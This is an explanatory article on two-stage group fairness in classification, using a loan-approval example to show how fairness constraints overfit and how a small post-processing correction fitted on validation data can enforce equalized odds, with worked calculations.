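# Two-stage group fairness: training a complex model, then correcting it with a few parameters on held-out data

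## Why a fairness constraint met in training can fail on new people

Two-stage group fairness is a way of building a classifier, a program that sorts people into yes and no, so that its errors fall evenly across groups such as men and women. A developer first fits a flexible model to one dataset, then uses a second dataset to fit a small adjustment to the model's outputs. The adjustment may be as few as four numbers. Developers use two stages because a model can satisfy a fairness requirement on its training data but violate it on other people. Flexible models are the most prone to this.

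Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) use the example of a lender in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. The lender wants to predict an outcome Y, which is 1 for an applicant who repays the loan and 0 for one who defaults. The features X are what the lender knows about the applicant: finances, education, driving and housing history, languages spoken, and household size. The lender compares the model's behaviour across groups defined by the attribute A, which here is sex, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women. The model computes a score R between 0 and 1 from the features, and sometimes from A as well. The score is higher for applicants who seem more likely to repay. The lender approves the loan when R is above a threshold t, and the decision Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

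Hiding A from the model does not solve the problem. Other features can stand in for A, and a flexible model will use them if they improve prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason and examine the decisions themselves.

### Fairness as equal error rates

Two rates describe how the lender treats a group. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of people who would default that get one anyway:

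TPR for group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

FPR for group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

Each combination of group and true outcome, such as women who repaid, is a cell. With two groups there are four cells, and each rate is the approval rate in one of them.

Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires both rates to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

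In plain words, once it is known whether someone would repay, that person's sex should make no further difference to the chance of a loan. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the y = 1 half:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and the rule places no condition on those who would default. Demographic parity ignores the outcome altogether:

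P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

It requires the lender to approve the same share of each group.

These criteria can conflict. If 800 of 1,000 men and 900 of 1,000 women would repay, a lender that approves 90% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in both groups satisfies equalized odds exactly. But it approves 720 + 60 = 780 men and 810 + 30 = 840 women, so demographic parity fails. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, when repayment rates differ between groups, while equalized odds always permits one. They also point out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and approving women more or less at random, as long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little data on one group.

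Real classifiers almost never satisfy equalized odds exactly, so a measure of the shortfall is needed. The gap is the larger of the two between-group differences:

gap = max( |TPR for men − TPR for women| , |FPR for men − FPR for women| )

A gap of zero is exact equalized odds, but requiring it in a sample is impractical, as Woodworth and colleagues show with a small example. If the sample has two repayers in one group and three in the other, the approval rate among repayers can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The rates match only if the lender approves all five repayers or none of them. A practical constraint therefore sets a tolerance, such as a gap of at most 0.05.

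The gap compares rates within cells rather than joint probabilities, such as the share of all applicants who are women, would repay and get a loan. This choice matters a good deal for small groups. Suppose women who would repay make up 0.5% of all applicants. A lender that rejected all of them would change that joint probability by at most half a percentage point, a tenth of the 0.05 tolerance, and would pass a test based on it. Within the cell, the approval rate for these women would be zero, and the gap would reveal it. The drawback is that the lender needs enough people in the smallest cell to estimate its rate, though Woodworth and colleagues see this as a useful incentive to collect data on minorities.

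### How a constraint overfits

A model fitted to a sample learns some patterns that hold generally and others that are accidents of who was in the sample. Learning the accidental patterns is called overfitting. If all eleven past borrowers with a certain combination of postcode and car happened to repay, a lender's model might treat that combination as a good sign, which would raise its accuracy on the old loans but not on new ones.

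A fairness constraint has the same problem, because the lender can only compute the gap from a sample. Suppose a classifier's true positive rates in the whole population are 65% for men and 55% for women, and the training set (the sample used to fit the model) contains 100 men and 100 women who repaid. In roughly 6% of such samples, the two rates will be within one point of each other by chance. That risk may be tolerable for a single classifier picked in advance, but a training algorithm searches an enormous number of candidates for one that is accurate and meets the constraint. Among 100 candidates that all have this ten-point gap in the population, and whose sampling errors are unrelated, about six will appear fair to within a point, and the search may well return one of them. A richer class of models contains more candidates that appear fair by chance.

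Woodworth and colleagues bounded the gap of a model trained under a fairness constraint, and their bound gets looser as the class of models gets more complex. They also constructed a case in which, with probability at least one half, the true gap grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so the effect of complexity is not just a weakness of the proof. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a theorem for demographic parity in which fairness measured on training data carries over to the population if the fitted model does not depend too heavily on the particular sample and neither group is vanishingly small.

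Many modern neural networks are large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Such a network makes no errors on that data, so its true positive rate there is 100% for both men and women, and its false positive rate is zero for both. The gap between the groups is therefore zero in training, however large it will be for new applicants. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, conclude that training data cannot give a meaningful measure of bias in this case.

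*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of some 200,000 celebrity photographs, with gender as the group attribute. Only 6% of the blond people in it are men, and ordinary networks miss blond men far more often than blond women. The researchers added MinDiff, a method from the TensorFlow software library that penalizes a network during training when its scores for blond men and blond women differ. In a network large enough to memorize the photographs, the difference in true positive rates on the training set fell to zero after about 20,000 steps, leaving nothing for the penalty to reduce. Yet the difference reported alongside the test error stayed at about 41 to 44 percentage points in the large networks, with or without the penalty. In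 one network too small to memorize the data, the strongest penalty reduced the difference from about 49 points to 37.

Veldanda and colleagues call the zero gap on the training set an "illusion of fairness". It arises for any criterion based on errors, but they note that it does not extend to demographic parity. A lender's perfectly fitted model approves exactly those who repaid, so if 80% of the men and 90% of the women repaid, approval rates on the training set differ by ten points. A demographic parity constraint can still overfit in the ordinary way, because a search over many models can find one that meets it on the training set by chance.

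*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) measures this effect in less extreme conditions. It compares fairness violations in training and in testing for classifiers trained under fairness constraints on several datasets, averaging over 100 runs. The table gives the results for one of the paper's algorithms when it used a single dataset both to fit the model and to enforce the constraint.

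| Dataset and model | Constraint | Worst violation in training | Worst violation in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear model | No group's false positive rate above the overall rate | 0 | 2.2 points |
| Adult (income), neural network | Each group's rate of positive predictions at least 80% of the overall rate | 0 | 1.1 points |
| COMPAS (reoffending), neural network | No group's true positive rate more than 5 points above the overall rate | none | 3.8 points |

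These numbers are modest, and on the crime data the constraint clearly worked, since the same kind of model without it broke the limit by 30 points in testing. The COMPAS result is more worrying. An unconstrained network broke the limit there by only 0.4 points in training but by 4.6 in testing. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct in the training data, and it reduced the testing violation only to 3.8 points. Cotter and colleagues chose networks larger than these datasets needed because such networks overfit, so this result shows what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does.

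The amount of training data matters too. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, and compared ordinary training with three methods that add a fairness penalty. All four produced models that were less fair on new data than on the training data, and the gap was largest when the training set was small. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties narrowed the gap slightly, while others widened it and in some cases doubled it.

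### Splitting the data and correcting the output

The two-stage method leaves the flexible model as it is and moves the enforcement of fairness to fresh data. In outline, the lender does the following:

1. It divides its past loans at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. It fits the first model, of whatever complexity it likes, on the training set, and then freezes it.
3. It runs the frozen model on the validation set, compares the outputs with who actually repaid in each group, and fits a correction: a simple rule that turns the first model's output into a final decision, with the gap inside the tolerance and as few extra errors as possible.
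4. It measures the gap and the accuracy of the finished system on the test set, which it has not used for anything else.

The correction needs both a separate validation set and a small number of parameters. The validation set must be separate because a model that has memorized the training set has no errors there to correct. On the validation set, the model makes the sort of errors it will make on new applicants, and the lender can see how they fall on each group. The correction must have few parameters because a model can overfit held-out data too. Cherepanova and colleagues found that tuning a whole network against a fairness penalty on held-out chest X-rays did not make it fairer in testing. A rule with a handful of adjustable numbers is far less likely to look fair on the validation set by chance, and Woodworth and colleagues proved that the resulting guarantee on the gap does not depend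 on the complexity of the first model.

The correction is what Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, a decision rule, possibly randomized, that uses only the first model's output and the group attribute. The final decision Ỹ must be independent of the features X once R and A (or Ŷ and A) are known. Two women with the same score then have the same chance of a loan, however different their finances and housing histories.

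When the first model's output is a plain yes or no, four probabilities describe every possible derived predictor for two groups:

p(ŷ, a) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a), for ŷ = 0 or 1 and a = 0 or 1

The lender might, for instance, approve 95% of the women whom the first model accepts and 10% of the women whom it rejects, and use two other percentages for men. When the first model outputs a score, the correction can set a different threshold for each group and, if that is not enough, choose at random between two thresholds. In either case, the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. The correction does not use the applicant's features again, and the lender can refit it as new repayment records come in without retraining the first model.

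### Where the method belongs and where it came from

Researchers usually sort fairness methods into three families by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, as MinDiff does, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the main advantage of each: repaired data can be used with any standard algorithm, intervening in training typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and adjusting outputs avoids retraining. The correction in the two-stage method is post-processing, but the full method can also include in-processing, because Woodworth and colleagues impose a looser fairness constraint while fitting the first model.

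Research and practice favour different kinds of method. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 341 methods, of which more than 200 intervened in training and only 56 adjusted outputs. Among the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% changed the data and 17.2% adjusted outputs. All the projects that adjusted outputs changed predicted labels with some probability, as a randomized derived predictor does.

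Hardt and colleagues introduced the correction in 2016 and showed how to find the best one, but they assumed that the lender knows the true rates in every cell. They argued that with two reasonably balanced groups only eight numbers are involved, and a sample is enough to estimate those very accurately. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that post-processing of this kind has since become a standard tool for equalizing error rates. In 2017 Woodworth and colleagues considered finite data. They split the sample in two, fitted the model on one part and the correction on the other, and worked out what the split guarantees. A year later Cotter and colleagues summarized the approach as fitting a complicated model on a training set and then "a simple correction on a ...". They also noted that it is limited by its reliance on equalized odds being a goal that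 a few numbers can reach without much loss of accuracy. Their paper extends the use of two datasets to constraints in general.

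## Training the first model: with or without a fairness constraint

A lender can often ignore fairness when training the complex first model and apply a simple correction afterward. But Woodworth and colleagues constrain the first model as well, because they found cases in which correcting an unconstrained model yields a rule no more accurate than a coin flip, even though an accurate and fair rule exists.

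### When correction leaves only a coin flip

In their simplest case, half of all applicants repay. The lender knows each applicant's group attribute A and a single feature X, both of which are either 0 or 1. A matches the outcome Y for 90% of applicants, and X matches it for 80%. X and A are unrelated among repayers and also among defaulters. The table shows 2,000 such applicants, with A = 1 for women and X = 1 for, say, a clean driving record.

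| Group | X | Repay | Default | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (A = 1) | 1 | 720 | 20 | 97.3% |
| Women (A = 1) | 0 | 180 | 80 | 69.2% |
| Men (A = 0) | 1 | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| Men (A = 0) | 0 | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

Sex is an absurdly good predictor of repayment here, but that keeps the arithmetic simple.

The most accurate classifier approves every type of applicant that is more likely than not to repay, which means all of the women and none of the men, so Ŷ = A. It misclassifies 200 applicants, the 100 women who default and the 100 men who would have repaid, for an error rate of 10%. Its gap is 1, the largest possible, because the true positive rate is 1 for women and 0 for men.

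Suppose the lender now tries to correct this classifier. A correction for two groups normally has four probabilities, but two of them have no effect here, since the first model never rejects a woman or accepts a man. What remains is a chance p of approval for every woman and a chance q for every man. Women who would repay and women who would default both get a loan with probability p, so both of the women's rates equal p, and both of the men's equal q. Equalized odds then requires p = q. Every applicant has the same chance of a loan, and the error is

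½ (1 − p) + ½ p = ½

whatever value of p the lender picks. Yet the rule Ŷ = X approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups, so it has a gap of zero and an error of 20%. The correction cannot reach that rule because the first model's output contains no trace of X.

Woodworth and colleagues state the example for any ε between 0 and 1/4, where A errs with probability ε and X with probability 2ε. The numbers above use ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.01 the gap is wider, because the fair rule Ŷ = X errs on 2% of applicants and the corrected classifier still errs on 50%.

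### Keeping the probabilities

The lender lost the information about X when it rounded both 97.3% and 69.2% to "approve". Suppose the first model instead outputs the probabilities, which are 0.973 and 0.692 for women with X = 1 and X = 0, and 0.308 and 0.027 for men. A threshold of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men then approves exactly the applicants with X = 1. This correction recovers Ŷ = X from a model trained without a fairness constraint. No rule with a gap of zero is more accurate in this population, so any rule that satisfies equalized odds must lose at least ten points of accuracy relative to Ŷ = A.

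However, a numerical output is not always a probability. Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure occurs with the hinge loss, the training objective of support vector machines. If the choice of model is unrestricted, the model that minimizes hinge loss in this example outputs +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, the same as the hard labels. Squared loss and logarithmic loss don't have this problem, because the true probabilities minimize them.

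Hardt and colleagues proved the general result behind this repair. Their starting point is the Bayes-optimal score, the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, including the group:

R*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

The best fair predictor that uses X and A can always take the form of a correction of R*. This is because we can replace any fair classifier with a substitute that uses only the score and the group. When a woman with a score of 0.7 applies, the substitute picks another woman with that score at random from the population and gives the applicant the decision that the original classifier would give the other woman. Women with a Bayes-optimal score of 0.7 have a 70% chance of repaying whatever their other features, so this swap doesn't change the joint distribution of decisions and outcomes. The substitute therefore has the same error rates in each group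 as the original. The argument works for any loss and for any fairness criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups.

No lender has the Bayes-optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the damage from using an approximation R. Their measure of distance, d, compares the two scores cell by cell. For each cell and each threshold t, take the share of people whose score exceeds t under R and under R*. The largest difference over all cells and thresholds is d:

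d = max over a, y and t of | P(R > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y) |

If each type of error costs at most 1, then some fair correction of R satisfies

expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best fair predictor + 2√2 · d

With d = 0.01, the penalty is at most 2.8 percentage points. The bound holds because replacing R* with R at any threshold changes each group's true and false positive rates by at most d. Both groups can therefore get close to the rates of the best fair predictor, and a little randomization makes their rates equal while keeping them close to that predictor's.

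The lender cannot compute d because it doesn't know R*, but the theorem indicates that the score can be wrong about individuals as long as the errors balance out and leave the right distribution in each cell. The correction can work even without the right distribution, provided the score ranks applicants well within each group. For example, halving every woman's score would make d large, but the lender could also halve the women's thresholds and make the same decisions as before.

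Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, give a similar bound in terms of individual errors. If the lender computes the fairness constraint exactly, the extra error for a yes-or-no outcome is at most twice the average absolute difference between the score and the true probability. A score that is off by two percentage points on average would then lower accuracy by at most four points. For predicting a number under demographic parity, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) likewise concludes that practitioners can focus on improving the ordinary model and then adapt it.

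Accuracy alone does not make a score fair. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved that as an unconstrained score approaches the Bayes-optimal one, it violates equalized odds more strongly. It also approaches calibration within each group, meaning that of the women with a score of 0.7, about 70% repay, and likewise for men. A lender that leaves the first model unconstrained should therefore expect an equalized odds gap that the correction, rather than better training, will have to remove.

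### Calibration is not enough

The guarantee weakens when the lender restricts the models it will consider, and most lenders do. They limit the number of features to keep a scorecard readable, or they penalize large coefficients to prevent overfitting. Woodworth and colleagues' second example uses the same population and trains with squared loss, which is lowest on average when predictions equal the true probabilities. But the model must now be linear, and the absolute values of its coefficients may sum to at most ½ − 2ε, which is 0.3 when ε = 0.1.

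With so small a budget, the best choice is to spend all of it on the better predictor. The fitted score is 0.35 + 0.3A, so every woman gets 0.65 and every man 0.35. Nothing about X survives, and the best fair correction is a constant score of 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25. The fair alternative 0.35 + 0.3X was available within the same budget and has a loss of 0.1825. (The paper prints a looser bound, equal to 0.2425 here, because of a slip in a sign.)

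A limit on the number of features has the same effect. If the model may use only one feature, the best score is 0.1 + 0.8A, which gives women 0.9 and men 0.1. Since 90% of the women repay and 10% of the men do, this score is perfectly calibrated in each group. Correcting it still produces a constant, because it doesn't distinguish between any two women or any two men. A calibration plot for each group, a common check, would not reveal this problem.

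*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger condition that is sufficient and doesn't require the Bayes-optimal score. The condition depends on the class of classifiers the model will be compared with, such as all short scorecards. The score is multicalibrated for that class if it is right on average among people with the same score and group, and still right on average when those people are split by the decisions of any classifier in the class. The one-feature score fails this test because every woman has a score of 0.9, but 97.3% of women with X = 1 repay and only 69.2% of those with X = 0 do.

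Correcting a multicalibrated score gives an error close to that of the best fair classifier in the class. If α measures how far the score is from perfect multicalibration, the excess error is at most 5α + 4√α. Because of the square root, α must be very small for this bound to be tight, and even α = 0.0001 allows an excess of about four percentage points. The theorem's fairness tolerance also weights each group's deviation by the group's size, so small groups can deviate more.

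In practice, scores may do well without meeting the multicalibration condition. Globus-Harris and colleagues corrected gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, which they had not made multicalibrated. They used Pennsylvania census data with overlapping groups by race and gender. With a tolerance of 0.01 on differences in false positive rates, the corrected classifier's largest violation was 0.0098 and its error was 19.9%. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found no sign of the counterexamples in large tabular datasets. They suggest that boosted trees come close to the Bayes-optimal score on such data, but they did not test images or text.

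### Building the constraint into training

If the first model must be a hard classifier, or must come from a restricted class, the lender can make fairness part of the training problem. Woodworth and colleagues' first stage is

minimize, over classifiers h in the class, the share of the training set that h gets wrong

subject to: gap of h on the training set < α

This works in the first example even with hard labels. There are only 16 deterministic classifiers based on X and A, since each group can have one of four rules: approve everyone, approve no one, follow X, or do the opposite of X. Any two of these four rules differ by at least 0.6 in one of the two rates, so for any tolerance below 0.6 both groups must have the same rule. Of the four classifiers left, Ŷ = X has the lowest error. The first model is then already fair in the population and needs no correction.

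The tolerance α should not be too tight. A classifier that is exactly fair in the population will show some gap in any sample, and a strict constraint would exclude it by accident. Woodworth and colleagues show that an exactly fair classifier passes with probability greater than 1 − δ/4 if

α ≥ 2 √( 2 ln(64/δ) / (nP) )

where n is the number of records before the lender splits them in half, and P is the share of the population in the smallest cell. With 100,000 loans, a smallest cell of 5% and δ = 0.05, this gives a tolerance of about 0.107. That is far looser than most lenders would want in the finished system. The first stage only has to bring the model near fairness, and the correction on fresh data does the rest, at a cost in added error no larger than the gap it removes.

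*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that the theory for both approaches needs strong assumptions: Hardt and colleagues' result requires the Bayes-optimal score, and Woodworth and colleagues' requires a perfectly fair predictor to exist. Any class that includes constant classifiers contains a perfectly fair predictor, since approving everyone is fair. But a guarantee of nearly matching the best fair classifier in the class is useful only if that classifier is accurate.

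Constrained training is most useful for models too restricted to fit the training data perfectly, because a network that memorizes its training set already satisfies any limit on the gap between groups in that set.

### Why exact constrained training is hard

Finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is intractable for almost any interesting class, with or without a fairness constraint. Machine learning usually avoids this by minimizing a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, which an algorithm can lower step by step without getting stuck in a local minimum. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the problem remains intractable under a fairness constraint, even with a convex loss.

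They consider linear predictors and require only that the final yes-or-no decisions be fair. The task is to find a predictor, linear or not, whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of that of the best fair linear predictor and whose gap is at most 1/8. If refuting random K-XOR formulas is computationally hard, no algorithm can do this in the worst case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. These formulas are large random systems of odd-or-even constraints on yes-or-no variables.

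The proof embeds a hard learning problem in a small group. Researchers already knew that, under the same assumption, it can be infeasible to find a classifier noticeably better than chance even when some linear rule is right more than 90% of the time. In Woodworth and colleagues' construction, the data for 1/16 of the population are of this kind. The other 15/16 consists of only two kinds of people, for whom a good rule is obvious, and that rule has the same error rates as the good linear rule in the small group. Without a fairness constraint, a learner could fit the majority and ignore the minority with little effect on overall error. Under equalized odds, a classifier with low error rates in the majority must have similarly low ones in the minority, so finding it would solve the hard problem.

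This result concerns the worst case, and developers do train models under fairness constraints. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) names AIF360 and Fairlearn as major fairness toolkits and describes penalty terms that balance fit to the data against fairness. The reductions approach instead replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary training runs. According to Globus-Harris and colleagues, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples the number of runs, and a lender that later changes its tolerance must start again. Exhaustive methods also exist for small, readable models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes FairCORELS, which learns short lists of if-then rules. It lists the available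 trade-offs between accuracy and fairness using branch and bound, a search that discards whole batches of candidates at once.

### A weaker criterion for linear models

Woodworth and colleagues' own way around the hardness result is to ask for less. Equalized correlations applies to a score R and restricts only its covariances with the group and the outcome:

cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A)

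In terms of correlations, this condition is corr(R, A) = corr(R, Y) × corr(Y, A). The score R may be correlated with the group A, but only as much as their correlations with the outcome Y account for. For a linear model, the condition is a single linear equation in the coefficients, so fitting the model under this constraint is tractable when the loss is convex.

For this criterion, with squared loss, training first and correcting afterwards costs nothing. If R is the ordinary least-squares predictor and all variables have mean zero, the best linear predictor with equalized correlations is

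R′ = R − c · ( A − R · cov(Y, A) / var(Y) )

where c depends only on the variances and covariances of R, A and Y. The lender needs no access to the features.

The population from the first example shows how this works. Code X, A and Y as −1 and +1, so that they have mean zero. Least squares gives R = 0.281X + 0.665A. Its correlation with A is 0.96, while the criterion allows only 0.67. The formula gives c = 1.422, and then

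R′ = 2.138R − 1.422A = 0.6X

The correction removed A completely and scaled up what remained. It succeeds here because ordinary least squares gives X some weight, which the correction can amplify. In the second example, that weight was zero under the tight budget, so the correction failed. The theorem therefore covers linear models fitted without a cap or penalty on their coefficients, and a lender that uses such a penalty cannot rely on it.

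Equalized correlations is also weaker than equalized odds in general. The two are equivalent for linear predictors when X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian, but a yes-or-no outcome is never Gaussian. Loan decisions made by thresholding R′ can still have a gap in error rates between groups, so the lender should measure the gap on the validation set and correct the decisions in the usual way.

### Choosing between the two

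An unconstrained score is the sensible default. It is cheaper to train, and the lender can later change its tolerance, or even its fairness criterion, by refitting only the correction. The lender can choose as follows:

1. **Train for probabilities.** Fit the first model with squared or logarithmic loss, keep the scores, and include A among the inputs where the law allows it, since the Bayes-optimal score in the theorem uses both X and A. If a vendor supplies only yes-or-no outputs, ask for the scores.
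2. **Measure the gap before correcting anything.** In an agricultural dataset examined in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), approval rates differed between groups by only 0.009, and fitting group thresholds raised the difference to 0.031. A model already inside the tolerance may be best left alone.
3. **Look for information the score has missed.** On data held back from training, take people in the same group with nearly the same score, and divide them by the decisions of a more flexible model. If the people that model accepts repay much more often than those it rejects, good calibration is no reassurance.
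4. **If the score fails that check, try a richer model first.** Allowing a second feature would have fixed the one-feature example at once. Constrain the first model when the restriction has to stay, for instance because a regulator requires a short scorecard, or when the system can only produce hard labels.

The check in step 3 relies on the recorded outcomes, which may be biased against one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that for several kinds of bias in the training data, training under an equal opportunity constraint recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true outcomes, which ordinary training may miss. A lender with good reason to suspect one of these kinds of bias therefore has a case for using the constraint, even if its score passes every check.

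## Fitting the correction, with a worked example

After freezing the first model, the lender runs it on the validation set and counts the approvals in each of the four cells. These counts give the true and false positive rates for each sex and the share of applicants in each cell. If the model outputs only a yes or a no, the lender can calculate the correction's four probabilities from these figures alone.

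### From four probabilities to new error rates

As before, p(1, a) is the chance of a loan for someone in group a whom the first model approves, and p(0, a) is the chance for someone it refuses. A defaulter can get a loan in two ways. Either the first model approves and the correction keeps the approval, or the first model refuses and the correction overturns the refusal. The same is true of a repayer, so the corrected rates are

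new FPR for group a = p(1, a) · FPR + p(0, a) · (1 − FPR)

new TPR for group a = p(1, a) · TPR + p(0, a) · (1 − TPR)

where the rates on the right are the first model's rates for that group. The same two probabilities appear in both lines because the correction can't tell a repayer from a defaulter. If it overturns a tenth of the men's refusals, it overturns on average a tenth among men who would repay and a tenth among men who would default.

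The overall error is also a weighted sum of these rates:

error = sum over groups of [ P(A = a, Y = 0) · new FPR + P(A = a, Y = 1) · (1 − new TPR) ]

Every expression here is linear in the four probabilities, so finding the best correction is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and almost instantly. Hardt and colleagues minimize the error, subject to equal new rates in the two groups and to each probability lying between 0 and 1. If a default costs the lender more than a missed good loan, the lender can weight the two kinds of error accordingly, and the problem stays linear.

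Equalized odds imposes two equations on the four unknown probabilities. A linear program with these constraints always has an optimal solution in which at least two of the probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, so the lender needs to randomize at most two of the four kinds of decision.

### What each group can reach

The problem is easier to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A perfect classifier sits at the top left, (0, 1). The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains the rules that ignore the applicant, such as approving 30% of people at random, which gives (0.3, 0.3).

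The lender has four ways of treating a group without any randomness, and each gives one point:

| Treatment of the group | p(1, a) | p(0, a) | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Keep the first model's decisions | 1 | 0 | (FPR, TPR) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Reverse every decision | 0 | 1 | (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR) |

Intermediate probabilities mix these treatments and produce the other points of the quadrilateral whose corners are the four points. Hardt and colleagues proved that a correction can reach every point of this quadrilateral and no point outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so a fair correction must place them where their two quadrilaterals overlap.

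The overlap always includes the diagonal, but rules on the diagonal are useless. *Attainability and Optimality* proves that a better randomized correction exists under mild assumptions. The important one is that the first model does better than chance within each group. Both quadrilaterals then extend above the diagonal from the same two endpoints, so they must share some area there. Doing better than chance overall is not enough. The classifier Ŷ = A from the previous section was right 90% of the time, but both of its quadrilaterals collapse onto the diagonal because it treats everyone in a group alike.

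### The lender's correction

Suppose that men and women apply in equal numbers and that half of each group would repay. The first model's false and true positive rates are 0.10 and 0.70 for men (group 0), and 0.25 and 0.85 for women (group 1). It misclassifies 20% of each group, but the gap between the groups is 0.15 in both rates. The model is stricter with men, refusing 30% of the men who would repay and only 15% of the women who would.

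Only the upper edges of the quadrilaterals matter, because a point below them has a lower true positive rate for the same false positive rate. The men's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.70) and then to (1, 1). The women's runs from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.85) and then to (1, 1). At low false positive rates the women's edge is the lower of the two and limits what a fair rule can do, while at higher rates the men's edge does. They cross where the women's first segment meets the men's second:

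women: TPR = 3.4 · FPR

men: TPR = 0.70 + (FPR − 0.10) / 3

Setting these equal gives FPR = 5/23 and TPR = 17/23, or about (0.217, 0.739).

This corner is the fair point with the lowest error. Because half of the applicants repay, a percentage point of false positive rate and a percentage point of true positive rate have equal weight in the error. Moving right toward the corner lowers the error, since each extra percentage point of false positive rate adds 3.4 percentage points of true positive rate. Past the corner, the gain drops to a third of a percentage point, so moving further raises the error.

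The probabilities follow from where the corner lies on each group's edge. For men it is between "keep the decisions" and "approve everyone", so the lender keeps all of the men's approvals and turns a share q of their refusals into approvals:

0.10 + 0.90q = 5/23, so q = 3/23, or about 13%

For women it is between "refuse everyone" and "keep the decisions", so the lender keeps a share k of their approvals and leaves their refusals alone:

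0.25k = 5/23, so k = 20/23, or about 87%

The true positive rates then match as well, since 0.70 + 0.30 × 3/23 and 0.85 × 20/23 both equal 17/23. The table shows the average result for 9,200 applicants.

| | Men who repay | Men who default | Women who repay | Women who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Approved by the first model | 1,610 | 230 | 1,955 | 575 |
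| Approved after correction | 1,700 | 500 | 1,700 | 500 |

Errors rise from 1,840 to 2,200, or from 20% to 23.9%. Among men, the correction gives loans to 90 more people who repay and 270 more who default. Among women, it denies loans to 255 more who would have repaid and 75 more who would have defaulted. Each group has 180 more errors than before. *Attainability and Optimality* points out that a corrected classifier of this kind performs no better than the first model did on its weakest group, and often worse. Here the error rate in both groups rises from 20% to 23.9%.

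The best point also depends on what each error costs. Here the corner remains the cheapest fair point as long as a default costs between one third and 3.4 times as much as a missed good loan. Lenders often lose far more on a default than they would have earned in interest. If a default costs five times as much as a missed good loan, lending to the men whom the first model approves is still profitable, but lending to the women it approves is not. The cheapest correction with equal rates is then to refuse everybody. The lender could avoid this if it had scores that let it pick out safer borrowers among the women.

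### Correcting a score

A hard label gives the lender one useful point per group. A score gives it a point for every threshold, and these points trace the group's ROC curve:

C_a(t) = ( P(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), P(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) )

A strict threshold gives a point near (0, 0) and a lenient one a point near (1, 1). If the groups' curves cross at a useful point, the lender can satisfy equalized odds exactly by setting one threshold for each group. The two thresholds will usually differ, because the same point on the graph can correspond to a score of 0.45 for men and 0.55 for women.

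Often the curves don't cross anywhere useful, but the lender can reach points off a group's curve by mixing two thresholds for that group. It approves everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. This gives a point on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve. All such mixtures fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. Hardt and colleagues showed that two thresholds per group are always enough, so the correction for two groups has at most six numbers, two thresholds and one mixing probability for each group.

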